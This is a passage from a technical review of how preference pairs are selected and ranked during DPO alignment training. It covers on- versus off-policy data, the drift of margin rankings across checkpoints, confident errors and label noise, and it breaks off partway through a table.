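| Llama-3 | Start (24.6%) | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3 | After off-policy round | +0.1 | +12.8 |
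| Llama-3 | After on-policy round | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr | Start (8.1%) | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr | After off-policy round | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr | After on-policy round | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 | Start (5.8%) | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2 | After off-policy round | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2 | After on-policy round | +1.5 | +1.3 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses, while Phi-2 always did better with the dataset's. Zephyr gained more from off-policy pairs at first, but after a round of training on them, it gained four times as much from its own responses.

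Sun and colleagues explain this with their "alignment stage assumption", which divides training into two stages. In the early "preference injection" stage, the model hasn't yet learned what good answers look like, and it learns most from diverse pairs. Once it can produce decent answers, it enters the "preference fine-tuning" stage, where high-quality pairs teach it the most. On this account, Llama-3 began in the later stage, Phi-2 never left the early one, and Zephyr moved from the early stage to the later one.

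The on-policy results alone can't show that the value of a fixed pair changes, because the model writes new pairs in each round. A further test on Zephyr comes closer to showing this, because it compared two sets of pairs that were both off-policy. One set was UltraFeedback. The other came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the same prompts, and its pairs were less diverse but of higher quality. From the starting model, training on the UltraFeedback pairs brought a gain of 12.7 points, and training on the Llama-written pairs brought 5.4. After a round of training on UltraFeedback pairs, the gains were 3.0 and 8.6, so the Llama-written pairs had become the better choice.

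This is good evidence that the value of whole groups of pairs can change during training, although it comes from one model and one benchmark. It is less clear whether it supports two distinct stages. Redundancy explains equally well why, for both Llama-3 and Zephyr, each kind of pair brought a larger gain after a round of the other kind than after a round of its own. But redundancy can only reduce a pair's value, so it doesn't explain why the Llama-written pairs became more useful to Zephyr after the first round.

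Sun and colleagues use PairRM to compare the policy's responses with the dataset's and predict which kind of pair a model needs. They place the model in the later stage and recommend on-policy pairs if the policy's responses win more than half the time. (The caption of their results table defines the score the opposite way, but only this definition fits their algorithm and thresholds.) The policy's responses won 62% to 69% of the time for Llama-3 and 23% to 25% for Phi-2, which is consistent with the hypothesis. For Zephyr, the figure rose from 40% to 66% after the off-policy round.

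The rule failed in one case. After an on-policy round, Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, so on-policy pairs should have helped more, but off-policy pairs added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs added 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, whose win rate fell to 46% after a correction for length. That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. It also implies that PairRM's uncorrected win rates can be misleading.

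They also point out that a policy can be in both stages at once, relative to different datasets or preference models. A "stage" therefore describes how the policy compares with a particular dataset, and the rule is close to training on whichever responses are currently better. Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, did better with off-policy pairs throughout, as predicted, but Pythia's win rate never reached 3%, so its results are weak evidence.

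### Why the chosen response sets a limit

A theorem by Pan and colleagues suggests why a dataset has less to offer once the policy's own answers are better. For a given prompt, let π_w be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and π_l the distribution of the rejected ones. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then proportional to

(π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β) × π_ref(y|x).

Among pairs that contain responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are π_w(a)π_l(b) to π_w(b)π_l(a). The DPO loss is lowest when the margin between a and b equals the logarithm of these odds. Solving for the policy gives the formula.

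The more common a response is among chosen responses relative to rejected ones, the more its probability rises. If it is twice as common, its probability relative to the reference model doubles when β = 1 and rises by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024 when β = 0.1, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference and rejected distributions cancel, so the best policy is exactly π_w, the distribution of chosen responses. Training then teaches the model to write like the source of the chosen responses, but no better than it.

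Changing the rejected responses matters less when both the old and new ones are unlike the chosen responses. Replacing a bad rejected answer with a terrible one hardly changes the ratio for good answers. This helps explain why Pan and colleagues found the chosen responses more important. With the quality gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

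The theorem doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Common labelling methods violate this assumption, because when an annotator picks the better of two responses, the label of each depends on the other. The theorem also describes whole distributions, whereas a typical dataset contains each response only once, as either chosen or rejected. The ratio computed from the data is therefore infinite or zero, and training stops long before it reaches the minimum that this ratio implies.

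Pan and colleagues also analysed DPO with fixed chosen responses and new rejected ones continually generated by the current policy. For small β, this is almost the same as imitating the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for drifting from the reference model. The rejected responses contribute little overall because the log-probability gradients of a model's own samples average to zero. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO raised the win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, while plain imitation raised it to 35.8%.

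With a fixed dataset, the rejected responses don't average out in this way, and their effect changes as the policy moves away from them. The theorem on the best policy doesn't capture that change. It gives the same end point regardless of the order of the pairs, so a curator can't use it to work out which pair would help most at a particular step.

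## How far the rankings move between checkpoints

A pair's margin changes when the policy trains on that pair or on others, so rankings of pairs should shift during training. The most direct measurement of this shift comes from Wu and colleagues, who scored the same mathematics pairs at three points in training.

### Three checkpoints, 4,134 pairs

Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and scored and ranked all 4,134 pairs with the current policy at steps 50, 150 and 250. The Spearman correlation between the early and late rankings fell below 0.5. They conclude that a subset fixed before training can't adapt as the policy changes. This result motivates SAGE, their method for re-scoring pairs during training.

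If the margins at both checkpoints roughly followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5, a filter that keeps half the pairs would select about 67% of the same pairs at both checkpoints, compared with 50% by chance. A filter that keeps only the top tenth would select about a third of the same pairs, compared with 10% by chance. The measured correlation was lower than 0.5, so the true overlaps were probably smaller. An early ranking would still have carried some information, but a strict filter run again at the later checkpoint would have replaced most of its selection.

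The "late" checkpoint also came fairly early, at step 250. Training on all the pairs takes about 775 steps with the default settings of Wu and colleagues (a batch size of 16 and three epochs), so this checkpoint is about a third of the way through. The rankings could settle down or reshuffle again after that.

### Why the score ranks pairs by margin

Wu and colleagues call their score gradient utility. With p = σ(m), the probability that the chosen response wins according to the policy, it is

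score = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε).

The gradient weight, 1 − p, is the steepness of the DPO loss as a function of the margin. The curvature of the loss, or how quickly that steepness changes, is p(1 − p). In Newton's method, a classical way to minimize a function, steepness squared divided by curvature is twice the decrease predicted from one step. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when p is close to zero. The score is meant to favour pairs with a strong signal and low curvature, where an update should be more reliable.

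Differentiating the score with respect to p gives

−(1 − p)(1 − p + 2ε) / (p(1 − p) + ε)².

For any p between 0 and 1 and any ε ≥ 0, this is negative, so the score falls as p rises. Since p rises with the margin, pairs with larger margins have lower scores. Ranking by this score therefore gives the same order as ranking from the smallest margin to the largest, by gradient weight, or by DPO loss. These rankings would all give the same Spearman correlation between two checkpoints.

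With ε = 0, the score simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which equals e^(−m). The table also shows an illustrative ε of 0.01.

| Margin m | Gradient weight 1 − p | Curvature p(1 − p) | Score, ε = 0 | Score, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 54.6 | 34.9 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Dividing by the curvature changes the spacing between the scores but never their order. The proof doesn't cover the length-adjusted score that SAGE uses to select pairs.

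So the measurement shows that the ranking of pairs by margin changes during training, but it doesn't show that their ranking by benefit to the final model changes too. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, margin predicted influence fairly well early in training but hardly at all later. The ranking by influence could therefore have changed either more or less than the ranking by margin.

The score may not even rank pairs by the size of their updates here, because Wu and colleagues train with NCA instead of DPO. If r is a response's β-scaled log-ratio, the margin is the chosen response's r minus the rejected one's. When NCA puts all its preference weight on the chosen response, it pushes that response up with strength 1 − 1.5σ(r) and the rejected one down with strength 0.5σ(r), each using the response's own r.

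Two pairs with a margin of 2 have the same gradient utility, but NCA can update them differently. If r is 0.69 for the chosen response and −1.31 for the rejected one, NCA does not push the chosen response in either direction and pushes the rejected one down with a strength of about 0.11. If the values are −1 and −3, the chosen response has lost probability, and NCA pushes it up with a strength of about 0.60.

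### How much of the movement could be chance

Wu and colleagues say the ranking changes because p depends on the policy, so a pair can go from informative to saturated. But saturation alone can't make one pair overtake another. If each pair's margin depended only on its own updates, with a constant gradient difference G and equally frequent steps, the pair with the longer G would rank higher throughout, even as its lead in gradient weight eventually shrank. For the ranking to change, something else must also play a part, such as updates on other pairs, changes in G, or the order in which the policy trains on the pairs.

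Chance could account for a lot of it if, as usual, all the margins started at zero.

Suppose each pair's margin moved up or down at random at every step, by amounts of the same typical size, with no pair more likely to rise or fall than any other. A margin at step 250 would then be the sum of 250 random movements, including the 50 that made up the margin at step 50. The Pearson correlation between margins at the two steps would be √(50/250), or about 0.45, and the Spearman correlation would be about 0.43. If instead every margin grew at its own steady rate, both correlations would be 1.

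A correlation below 0.5 is therefore about what a random walk would produce. Real training isn't a pure random walk, and the expected correlation would be lower if the learning rate started low and then rose, or higher if it fell over the run. Still, the published result doesn't rule out that most of the early ranking was noise.

Even random movement in the rankings affects training within a run. Under DPO, a pair that happens to have a low margin at step 250 gets a large gradient weight. But another run with the data in a different order would produce a different early ranking, so filtering by an early ranking would be close to selecting pairs at random.

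The missing control is the correlation between the rankings from two runs at the same step that differ only in random seed. If the two runs agreed closely at step 50 and the ranking had still changed by step 250, the change would be a systematic effect of training. If they agreed only weakly at step 50, we would expect a low correlation over time even without such an effect. Wu and colleagues trained this model with five seeds, but they compared the runs' benchmark scores and not their rankings of pairs.

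If the rankings move because the margins are noisy, a curator can average each pair's margin over several short warm-up runs and then filter once. Averaging early scores won't help if the underlying order changes as the policy learns.

### Pairs the policy has and hasn't trained on

At 16 pairs per step, one pass through 4,134 pairs takes about 258 steps, so all three checkpoints fall within the first epoch. By step 50, the policy has trained on 800 pairs, or 19% of the data. By step 150 it has trained on 2,400 (58%), and by step 250 on 4,000 (97%).

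Training directly on a pair usually raises its margin. By step 50, the policy has trained on the 800 pairs in the first batches but not on the other 3,334. By step 250, it has trained on almost all of them. Part of the change in rankings may therefore reflect only the order of the data. A filter that kept the low-margin pairs at step 50 would tend to keep pairs the policy hadn't trained on yet, regardless of their content.

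The size of this effect is unknown, because training on similar pairs also changes a pair's margin. Scoring the pairs at the end of each epoch, when all have had the same number of updates, would remove most of the problem. Scoring pairs that the policy never trains on would also remove most of it.

These counts are based on the assumption that the policy trained on every pair. Wu and colleagues say that it trained on their preference corpus, but a related measurement at the same checkpoints used SAGE's candidate pools, so the checkpoints may have come from a SAGE run. If so, the policy would have skipped some pairs and trained mostly on easy ones at first, and the change in ranking would be partly due to SAGE's schedule.

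The result also comes from one small model and one subject. The responses are long chains of reasoning, and a judge model rated the rejected solution as obviously flawed in 3,018 of the 4,134 pairs. If many pairs are about equally easy, their margins may lie close together, so small changes in margin can change their ranks a lot. Conversational data has more varied prompts and less certain labels, and it isn't clear whether that would make the order more or less stable.

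### Sixteen pairs over 30,000 steps

Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked the DPO loss of 16 pairs from step 0 to step 30,000. They measure each pair's difficulty by its loss relative to the others, and present the loss curves as evidence that relative difficulty changes with the model's state. Their scheduling method, SamS, builds on this idea. (A different team proved the theorem about resetting the reference model.)

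The curves track the same kind of ranking that Wu and colleagues measured, but over much longer training. Huang and colleagues don't name the model or data behind the curves, but at SamS's usual batch size of 64, 30,000 steps would be about 12 passes through Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

The curves also come without a rank correlation, and 16 pairs would be too few to estimate one precisely. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.8. The curves show that losses can change at different rates, but not how much of a whole dataset changes rank. As with the larger measurement, there is no second run to show how much of the change is due to chance.

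### Held-out pairs after a change of objective

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) avoided two of these problems by scoring pairs that the policy never trained on and using a margin that doesn't start at zero. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective, such as helpfulness, and then on another, such as harmlessness. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters.

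They tested two objectives in both orders on each of four datasets. Before and after the second stage, they scored between 422 and 1,000 held-out pairs from the first objective. A pair's margin is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's, with no reference model. The table shows how the second stage changed this margin for the quarter of pairs with the lowest margins after the first stage and the quarter with the highest.

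| Dataset | First objective → second | Pairs whose margin rose | Change in lowest quarter | Change in highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | harmless → helpful | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| Anthropic dialogue | helpful → harmless | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity → coherence | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence → verbosity | 43.1% | +0.035 | −0.019 |
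| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless → helpful | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful → harmless | 51.3% | +0.017 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following → honesty | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty → instruction-following | 78.3% | +0.019 | +1.027 |

Averages can hide a lot of this movement. When harmlessness training came first on the Anthropic data, the average margin fell by only 0.013 in the second stage, but nearly half the pairs gained margin while the rest lost it.

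The gap between the highest and lowest quarters of pairs widened in six of the eight cases, though only slightly on the Anthropic data. A widening gap tends to preserve the order between groups. On UltraFeedback, the highest-ranked pairs moved much further ahead of the others. When helpfulness training came first on the Anthropic data, the highest-ranked pairs fell the most and moved closer to the rest, which makes rank changes more likely.

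Some of that narrowing may be regression to the mean. A few pairs will be in the top quarter because the last batches of the first stage happened to raise their rank, and further training will tend to undo that. Regression to the mean can't explain the widening on UltraFeedback.

Bhandari and colleagues don't report rank correlations, and averages for each quarter don't show how pairs moved within it. The results all come from one random seed. The second stage also introduced new data with a different goal, so the experiment doesn't measure how rankings change while a model keeps training on one dataset.

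The choice of margin also affects how far the rankings move. Unlike a DPO margin, the one used here includes the starting model's preferences, which may differ widely between pairs. Those initial differences can keep the ranking stable even if the changes during training are quite random. The same should apply to SimPO, whose score uses a very similar length-normalized difference, so a SimPO ranking may go out of date more slowly than a DPO ranking. This would be easy to test by computing both scores at the same checkpoints.

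Bhandari and colleagues also looked for direct conflict between the objectives. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the gradient on a fixed batch from the first objective. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, stayed between −0.007 and +0.028 on average. They take this as evidence that the margins changed through indirect effects rather than direct conflict.

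That reading is plausible for strong conflict but less convincing for weak conflict. With about 84 million trainable parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.0001. Noise in small-batch gradients also brings their measured similarity closer to zero. A slight but consistent agreement or disagreement could still move margins over hundreds of steps.

### What a pretraining study adds

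Researchers have saved far more checkpoints from pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied 18 configurations of the Pythia models, each with 154 checkpoints. They define a text's influence as how far an update on it moves the model's parameters towards their final values. Their target is therefore the final model, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the loss on held-out pairs.

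To test how much the choice of target matters, they replaced the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, with earlier ones and re-ranked 1,000 texts from each of five short stretches of training, starting at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000. With step 140,000 as the target, the rankings hardly changed, and their mean Spearman correlation with the original rankings was 0.997. With step 30,000 as the target, the mean correlation was −0.554.

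These numbers show how the rankings change with the target, not over time, because the texts and the policy states used to score them stayed the same. When the replacement target comes before the stretch being scored, moving "towards" it largely means undoing training, so the ranking should roughly reverse. We can make a simple prediction by assigning a correlation of 1 to each stretch before the target and −1 to each stretch after it, then taking the average.

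| Target checkpoint | Stretches before the target | Simple prediction | Reported mean Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 of 5 | −0.6 | −0.554 |
| 70,000 | 2 of 5 | −0.2 | −0.174 |
| 120,000 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.566 |
| 140,000 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.997 |

The prediction fits the averages closely, but averages can't confirm the pattern for each stretch separately. Most of the apparent instability probably comes from placing the target in the model's past. The test shows that an influence ranking depends on its target, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a ranking with a fixed target goes out of date.

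Another test in the same study addresses that question more directly. Computing exact influence requires the model's parameters at every step, so Nishida and colleagues normally use the most recent saved checkpoint instead, which can be up to 1,000 steps old. To check this approximation, they retrained a 70-million-parameter model through three stretches of training and saved every step. For the stretches starting at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the Spearman correlations between approximate and exact scores were 0.59, 0.81 and 0.95, respectively.

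Scores from an older checkpoint were therefore much more reliable late in training than early. Nishida and colleagues attribute this to the parameters changing less between checkpoints as training proceeds. The shortcut also approximates the effect of the other texts in a batch, so checkpoint age isn't the only source of error. If preference training behaves similarly, an early ranking would go out of date faster than a later one. But preference runs are much shorter, and early DPO rankings have the added problem that they start from a tie.

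Nishida and colleagues found that literature was more prominent among influential texts early in training, and science and technology were more prominent later, though the pattern differed between model sizes. They then compared runs with different initial parameters or data orders, a control missing from the measurement on preference pairs. Data order seemed to matter slightly more than the initial parameters, but the broad pattern for each model size held in every run except one in which training had failed. The changes for whole subjects are therefore unlikely to be just chance, though the ranks of individual texts could still vary a lot between runs.

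### A measurement that could settle the question

A better test could start with the same 4,134 pairs and set aside about 500 that the policy never trains on. The researchers would train at least five runs with different data orders and score all the pairs at the end of each epoch and at a few points in between. At each checkpoint they would record the margin, the full length of the gradient and an influence score, because the rankings these measures produce may change at different speeds. Comparing trained pairs with held-out ones would show how much of the movement in the rankings comes from training on the pairs themselves.

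*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ranks training configurations rather than preference pairs, and computes the Spearman correlation between the ranking at each intermediate step and the final ranking. The intermediate rankings became informative about the final one early in training, but how quickly depended on model size and objective, and several of the correlation curves fluctuated afterwards. Presenting the results for pairs in the same way would show when, if ever, their ranking settles.

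To separate systematic change from chance, the researchers would need three correlations for any two checkpoints. Call the correlation between different runs at the early checkpoint a, and at the late checkpoint b. Let c be the correlation between the early ranking in one run and the late ranking in another. A standard correction for noisy measurements then estimates the agreement between the underlying rankings as

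c / √(ab).

If a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and c is 0.49, the corrected correlation is about 1. The underlying order hasn't changed, even though c, the measured correlation over time, is below 0.5. If a and b are both 0.9 and c is 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.5, which would be good evidence that the pairs' usefulness changes systematically during training. The correction assumes that the noise in different runs is independent, and it becomes unstable when a or b is close to zero.

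Even a clear change in the corrected ranking wouldn't show that an old ranking leads to a worse model. To test that, the researchers could continue training three copies of the policy from the end of the second epoch. One copy would train on the half of the pairs that rank highest by current scores, another on the half that ranked highest at the end of the first epoch, and the third on a random half. The researchers would train all three for the same number of steps, then compare them on fresh test prompts reserved for that comparison.

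If the current scores produced better models than the old ones across the five runs, by more than the normal variation between runs, that would be direct evidence that drift matters for selection. If both did equally well and beat the random half, the early ranking would be good enough despite the reshuffling. If neither beat the random half, the score would be a poor guide whether it was computed early or recently. Each scoring rule needs only ten extra continuations, plus five with random halves that all the rules can share, whereas leave-one-out values need thousands of runs. The experiment would then need repeating on conversational data and with a larger model, using DPO as well as NCA.

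## Confident errors: the best lessons or the wrong labels?

A confident error is a pair with a strongly negative margin, and therefore a gradient weight close to 1. The resulting large update corrects a real mistake if the label is right, but trains the model to make one if the label is wrong. The margin doesn't show which case applies, so selecting pairs by margin requires assuming either that these labels are right or that they are wrong.

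Researchers disagree about whether to favour pairs with large or small margins. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, call the existing findings contradictory. *Less is More* favours large margins because noisy data harms DPO. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours small margins and reports beating five other approaches with 10% of the data.

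### The case for keeping confident errors

Wu and colleagues rank pairs by gradient utility, which is highest for pairs that combine a strong correction with low curvature. They call these pairs "stable confident errors". But in this score, the margin alone determines both the strength of the correction and the curvature, so every pair with a strongly negative margin counts as stable.

They also measured curvature in the model's parameters, which the margin doesn't determine. The high-curvature pairs that their SAGE method tends to skip produced gradient spikes in 21% of the steps that used them, compared with 5% for the low-curvature pairs it keeps.

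Training with SAGE gave an average accuracy of 37.3% on eight mathematics benchmarks over five seeds, compared with 36.1% for training on every pair. This is reasonable evidence for the method but weaker evidence that confident errors are useful, because Wu and colleagues never trained on confident errors alone. SAGE worked well when it kept 40% to 60% of the pairs it scored, and many of those probably had positive margins.

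SAGE's selection score can even rank a confident error below a pair with a positive margin. If we ignore the small constant ε, the score is

(e^(−r_c) + e^(r_r)) / L,

where r_c and r_r are the β-scaled log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and L is their total length in tokens. A pair with r_c = −1 and r_r = 1 has a margin of −2, and the sum in brackets is 5.4. With r_c = −3 and r_r = −5, the margin is +2 but the sum is 20.1, because the chosen response has lost so much probability. Some of SAGE's benefit may therefore come from restoring the probability of chosen responses, rather than from correcting confident errors.

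### The case for dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity and that training on them makes the model worse. They measure a pair's difficulty by its learned step, the step after which its margin stays above 0.4. They measure this only on pairs the policy doesn't train on, so a pair can't seem easy just because it appeared early in training.

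One study recorded the learned steps of 300 UltraFeedback pairs in 40 runs, training each of four models, with two to nine billion parameters, on ten different subsets. The order of learning was consistent across runs, so at least on conversational data, differences between pairs don't come mainly from chance. This partly fills the gap left by Wu and colleagues, who didn't compare rankings between runs. But a learned step summarizes a whole run, so it doesn't show whether rankings from different runs already agree after the first 50 steps.

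Utility drift can also occur when the policy learns pairs in the same order in every run. If it always learns a certain pair by step 100, it will have little left to learn from that pair at step 600.

Finding the learned step requires scoring the pairs after every update, so Gao and colleagues select pairs with a measure that takes less computation. They split the training set into random halves, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each pair's loss under the model that didn't train on it. They repeat this with two more splits and average each pair's three losses. This validation loss and the learned step, both averaged over the runs, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 in each of the four models.

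The pairs with the highest validation loss have the lowest margins, so they would also have the highest gradient utility if Wu and colleagues scored them with the same models. The two teams therefore disagree about the same end of the ranking, although Wu and colleagues score pairs during training and Gao and colleagues use separate models that have finished training.

Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback's pairs, in order from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with Selective DPO, compared with 15.1% with standard DPO, and Llama-3-8B reached 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. These gains may be overstated, because the standard DPO scores came from the SimPO paper and the researchers used AlpacaEval 2's prompts both to choose how many pairs to keep and to test the result.

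Their own comparisons, with three seeds per setting, support the same conclusion. Four models did better when trained only on easier pairs, both on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller and more carefully curated dataset. Shuffling the easier pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

The filter did lower scores in mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school-level problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the removal of hard pairs, many of which involve mathematics. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points compared with ordinary DPO, so some of the pairs that hurt the chat results may have been useful for learning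 mathematics.

### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that wrong labels aren't the main problem. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and Mistral's performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

This test could detect only a very high rate of label noise. If a quarter of the hardest pairs had the wrong label, swapping all the labels would correct that quarter but make the other three quarters wrong. The result is good evidence that most of the hard pairs are labelled correctly, but a minority could still be mislabelled and do harm.

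A more selective correction, which used a separate reward model to choose which UltraFeedback labels to swap, also helped little. It raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This is better evidence that label noise isn't the whole explanation, provided the reward model finds most of the wrong labels.

The examples in the paper suggest mixed causes. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the chosen response answers the question, while the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing. In the hardest pairs, some labels look reversed. For example, one prompt asks the model to punctuate a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response does this neatly, while the chosen response adds a long travel guide. Gao and colleagues say the very hardest pairs are probably mislabelled.

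Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline, the labels look correct but the tasks take more skill. One task is to add an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one, and another is to translate Japanese into Filipino. A small model might learn the style of the right answer from such a pair without learning how to produce the answer itself.

Experiments with three sizes of Qwen2.5 fit this explanation. When the models trained on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. But a larger model may also be better at recognizing wrong labels, which would push more of the mislabelled pairs to the very end of its ranking. The peak would then come later even if wrong labels caused all the harm.

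### The middle third by influence

Unlike a margin, the influence score depends on the direction of an update. Zhang and colleagues tested whether pairs with higher influence scores are better to train on. They used the five-epoch runs on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which they had compared influence with margins.

At the end of each epoch, they divided the training pairs into three equal groups by their influence on the loss on 3,000 validation pairs. They then continued training from that checkpoint on each group separately and tested the resulting models on 300 other pairs. Training on the middle third generalized best, with test loss falling steadily and the average test margin rising.

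When the model was trained on the lowest-scoring third, training loss fell but test loss rose, and the average test margin became negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these pairs are probably noisy or ambiguous. That is plausible, but the result doesn't establish it. A low score already means that a pair's update does little to lower the loss on validation pairs, or even raises it, and the test pairs come from the same dataset. Correctly labelled pairs that express an unusual preference could also score low.

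With the highest-scoring third, test loss fell and then rose, even though the average test margin kept increasing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which a few pairs gain very large margins while the margins of many others shrink.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten test pairs all start with a margin of 0.5, so the average loss is 0.47. After more training, two have a margin of 6 and the other eight have fallen to 0. The average margin has risen to 1.2, but the average loss is now 0.55. Much of the rise to 6 barely reduced the loss on those two pairs, because a pair's loss is close to zero well before its margin gets that large.

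Zhang and colleagues therefore propose the truncated influence function, which equals 1 if a pair's influence lies between a lower and an upper threshold, and 0 otherwise. They train only on pairs with a value of 1. They justify the upper threshold by pointing out that the validation labels are subjective, so a pair that matches them extremely well may reflect the quirks of that validation set.

Redundancy could also explain the result. The highest-scoring pairs all point strongly in the validation direction, and hundreds of them together may push the policy too far that way. Removing near-duplicates from the top third before training would help separate the two explanations.

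The truncated rule also worked in a full training run, although only on a small model. Pythia-410M had a win rate of 85.4% on UltraFeedback prompts when trained on the pairs the rule selected, and 75.3% when trained on all the pairs.

These results suggest that confident errors can be either helpful or harmful. A gradient weight near 1 increases the magnitude of a pair's influence score, whether positive or negative, so a mislabelled confident error will tend to have a strongly negative score, while a correctly labelled one can have a strongly positive score. The truncated rule would discard both. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, though, margins tracked influence early in training but not later, so most confident errors were probably in the harmful bottom third at first, but not necessarily by the fifth epoch.

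### Skipping pairs that oppose the rest of the batch

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compares gradient directions, but without held-out pairs. Its method, Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), takes the inner product of each pair's gradient with the average gradient of the pairs in the current batch, and skips the pair for that update if the result is negative. The pair stays in the dataset and may contribute to a later step.

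The basic version includes the pair's own gradient in the average. A gradient's inner product with itself is always positive, so a pair with a very large gradient can pass the test even when that gradient opposes the others. This tends to favor confident errors because their gradient weights are large. A second version, DTV-Loo, leaves the pair's own gradient out of the average.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with DPO, using five seeds. They tested the original dataset and versions with 20% or 40% of the pairs corrupted. In each corrupted pair, they replaced the chosen response with a rejected response to a different prompt, and the rejected response with a chosen response to another. This is cruder than ordinary label noise, where both responses normally address the prompt.

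The baseline removed either the 5% or the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins in each batch, which is close to dropping confident errors. Removing 10% worked better than removing 5%. The table shows how often the final model ordered uncorrupted test pairs correctly. The p-values compare DTV-Loo with removing 10%, and a low value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

| Corrupted pairs | Ordinary DPO | Lowest-margin 10% removed | DTV-Loo | p-value |
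|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 50.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.0% | 0.02 |

DTV-Loo helps mainly when many labels are bad. On the original data, its lead over the margin filter was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. With 40% corruption, the lead grew to 3.4 points. Averaged over training, accuracy on held-out pairs was higher with DTV-Loo by 0.7, 1.8 and 2.7 points as corruption increased, and these differences were statistically clear.

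The margin filter provides more direct evidence about confident errors. Even without added corruption, removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins raised accuracy by 2.6 points over ordinary DPO, while removing a random 10% raised it by only 0.3. On this dataset, training on the lowest-margin pairs lowered accuracy overall.

All these accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the benefits didn't carry over reliably to other tests. On the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, DTV-Loo scored 42.4% after training on the original data, compared with 49.4% for ordinary DPO. The two methods scored about the same on two other instruction-following benchmarks.

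DTV also relies on most of each batch pointing in a useful direction. A few correct mathematics pairs in a batch of casual conversation could oppose the average and never contribute. The average may also become less reliable during training, because correctly labelled pairs lose gradient weight as the policy learns them. If 60% of a batch had correct labels and an average weight of 0.3, and 40% had wrong labels and an average weight of 0.7, the wrong labels would account for more of the total (0.28 against 0.18). The experiment lasted only 115 steps with β = 0.01, so most weights probably stayed near one half and this problem may not have had time to develop.

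### Why the same rule can help in mathematics and harm in chat

Label quality most likely explains the disagreement. Wu and colleagues filtered their mathematics pairs by final answer, so reversed labels should be rare. UltraFeedback's labels come from judgements of open-ended answers, where people can reasonably disagree and a judge may reward the wrong qualities.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60% of mislabelled pairs become confident errors, because the rest of the data teaches the policy the opposite preference, and only 5% of correctly labelled pairs do. The table applies these rates to two sets of 10,000 pairs.

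| Label noise | Mislabelled confident errors | Correct confident errors | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
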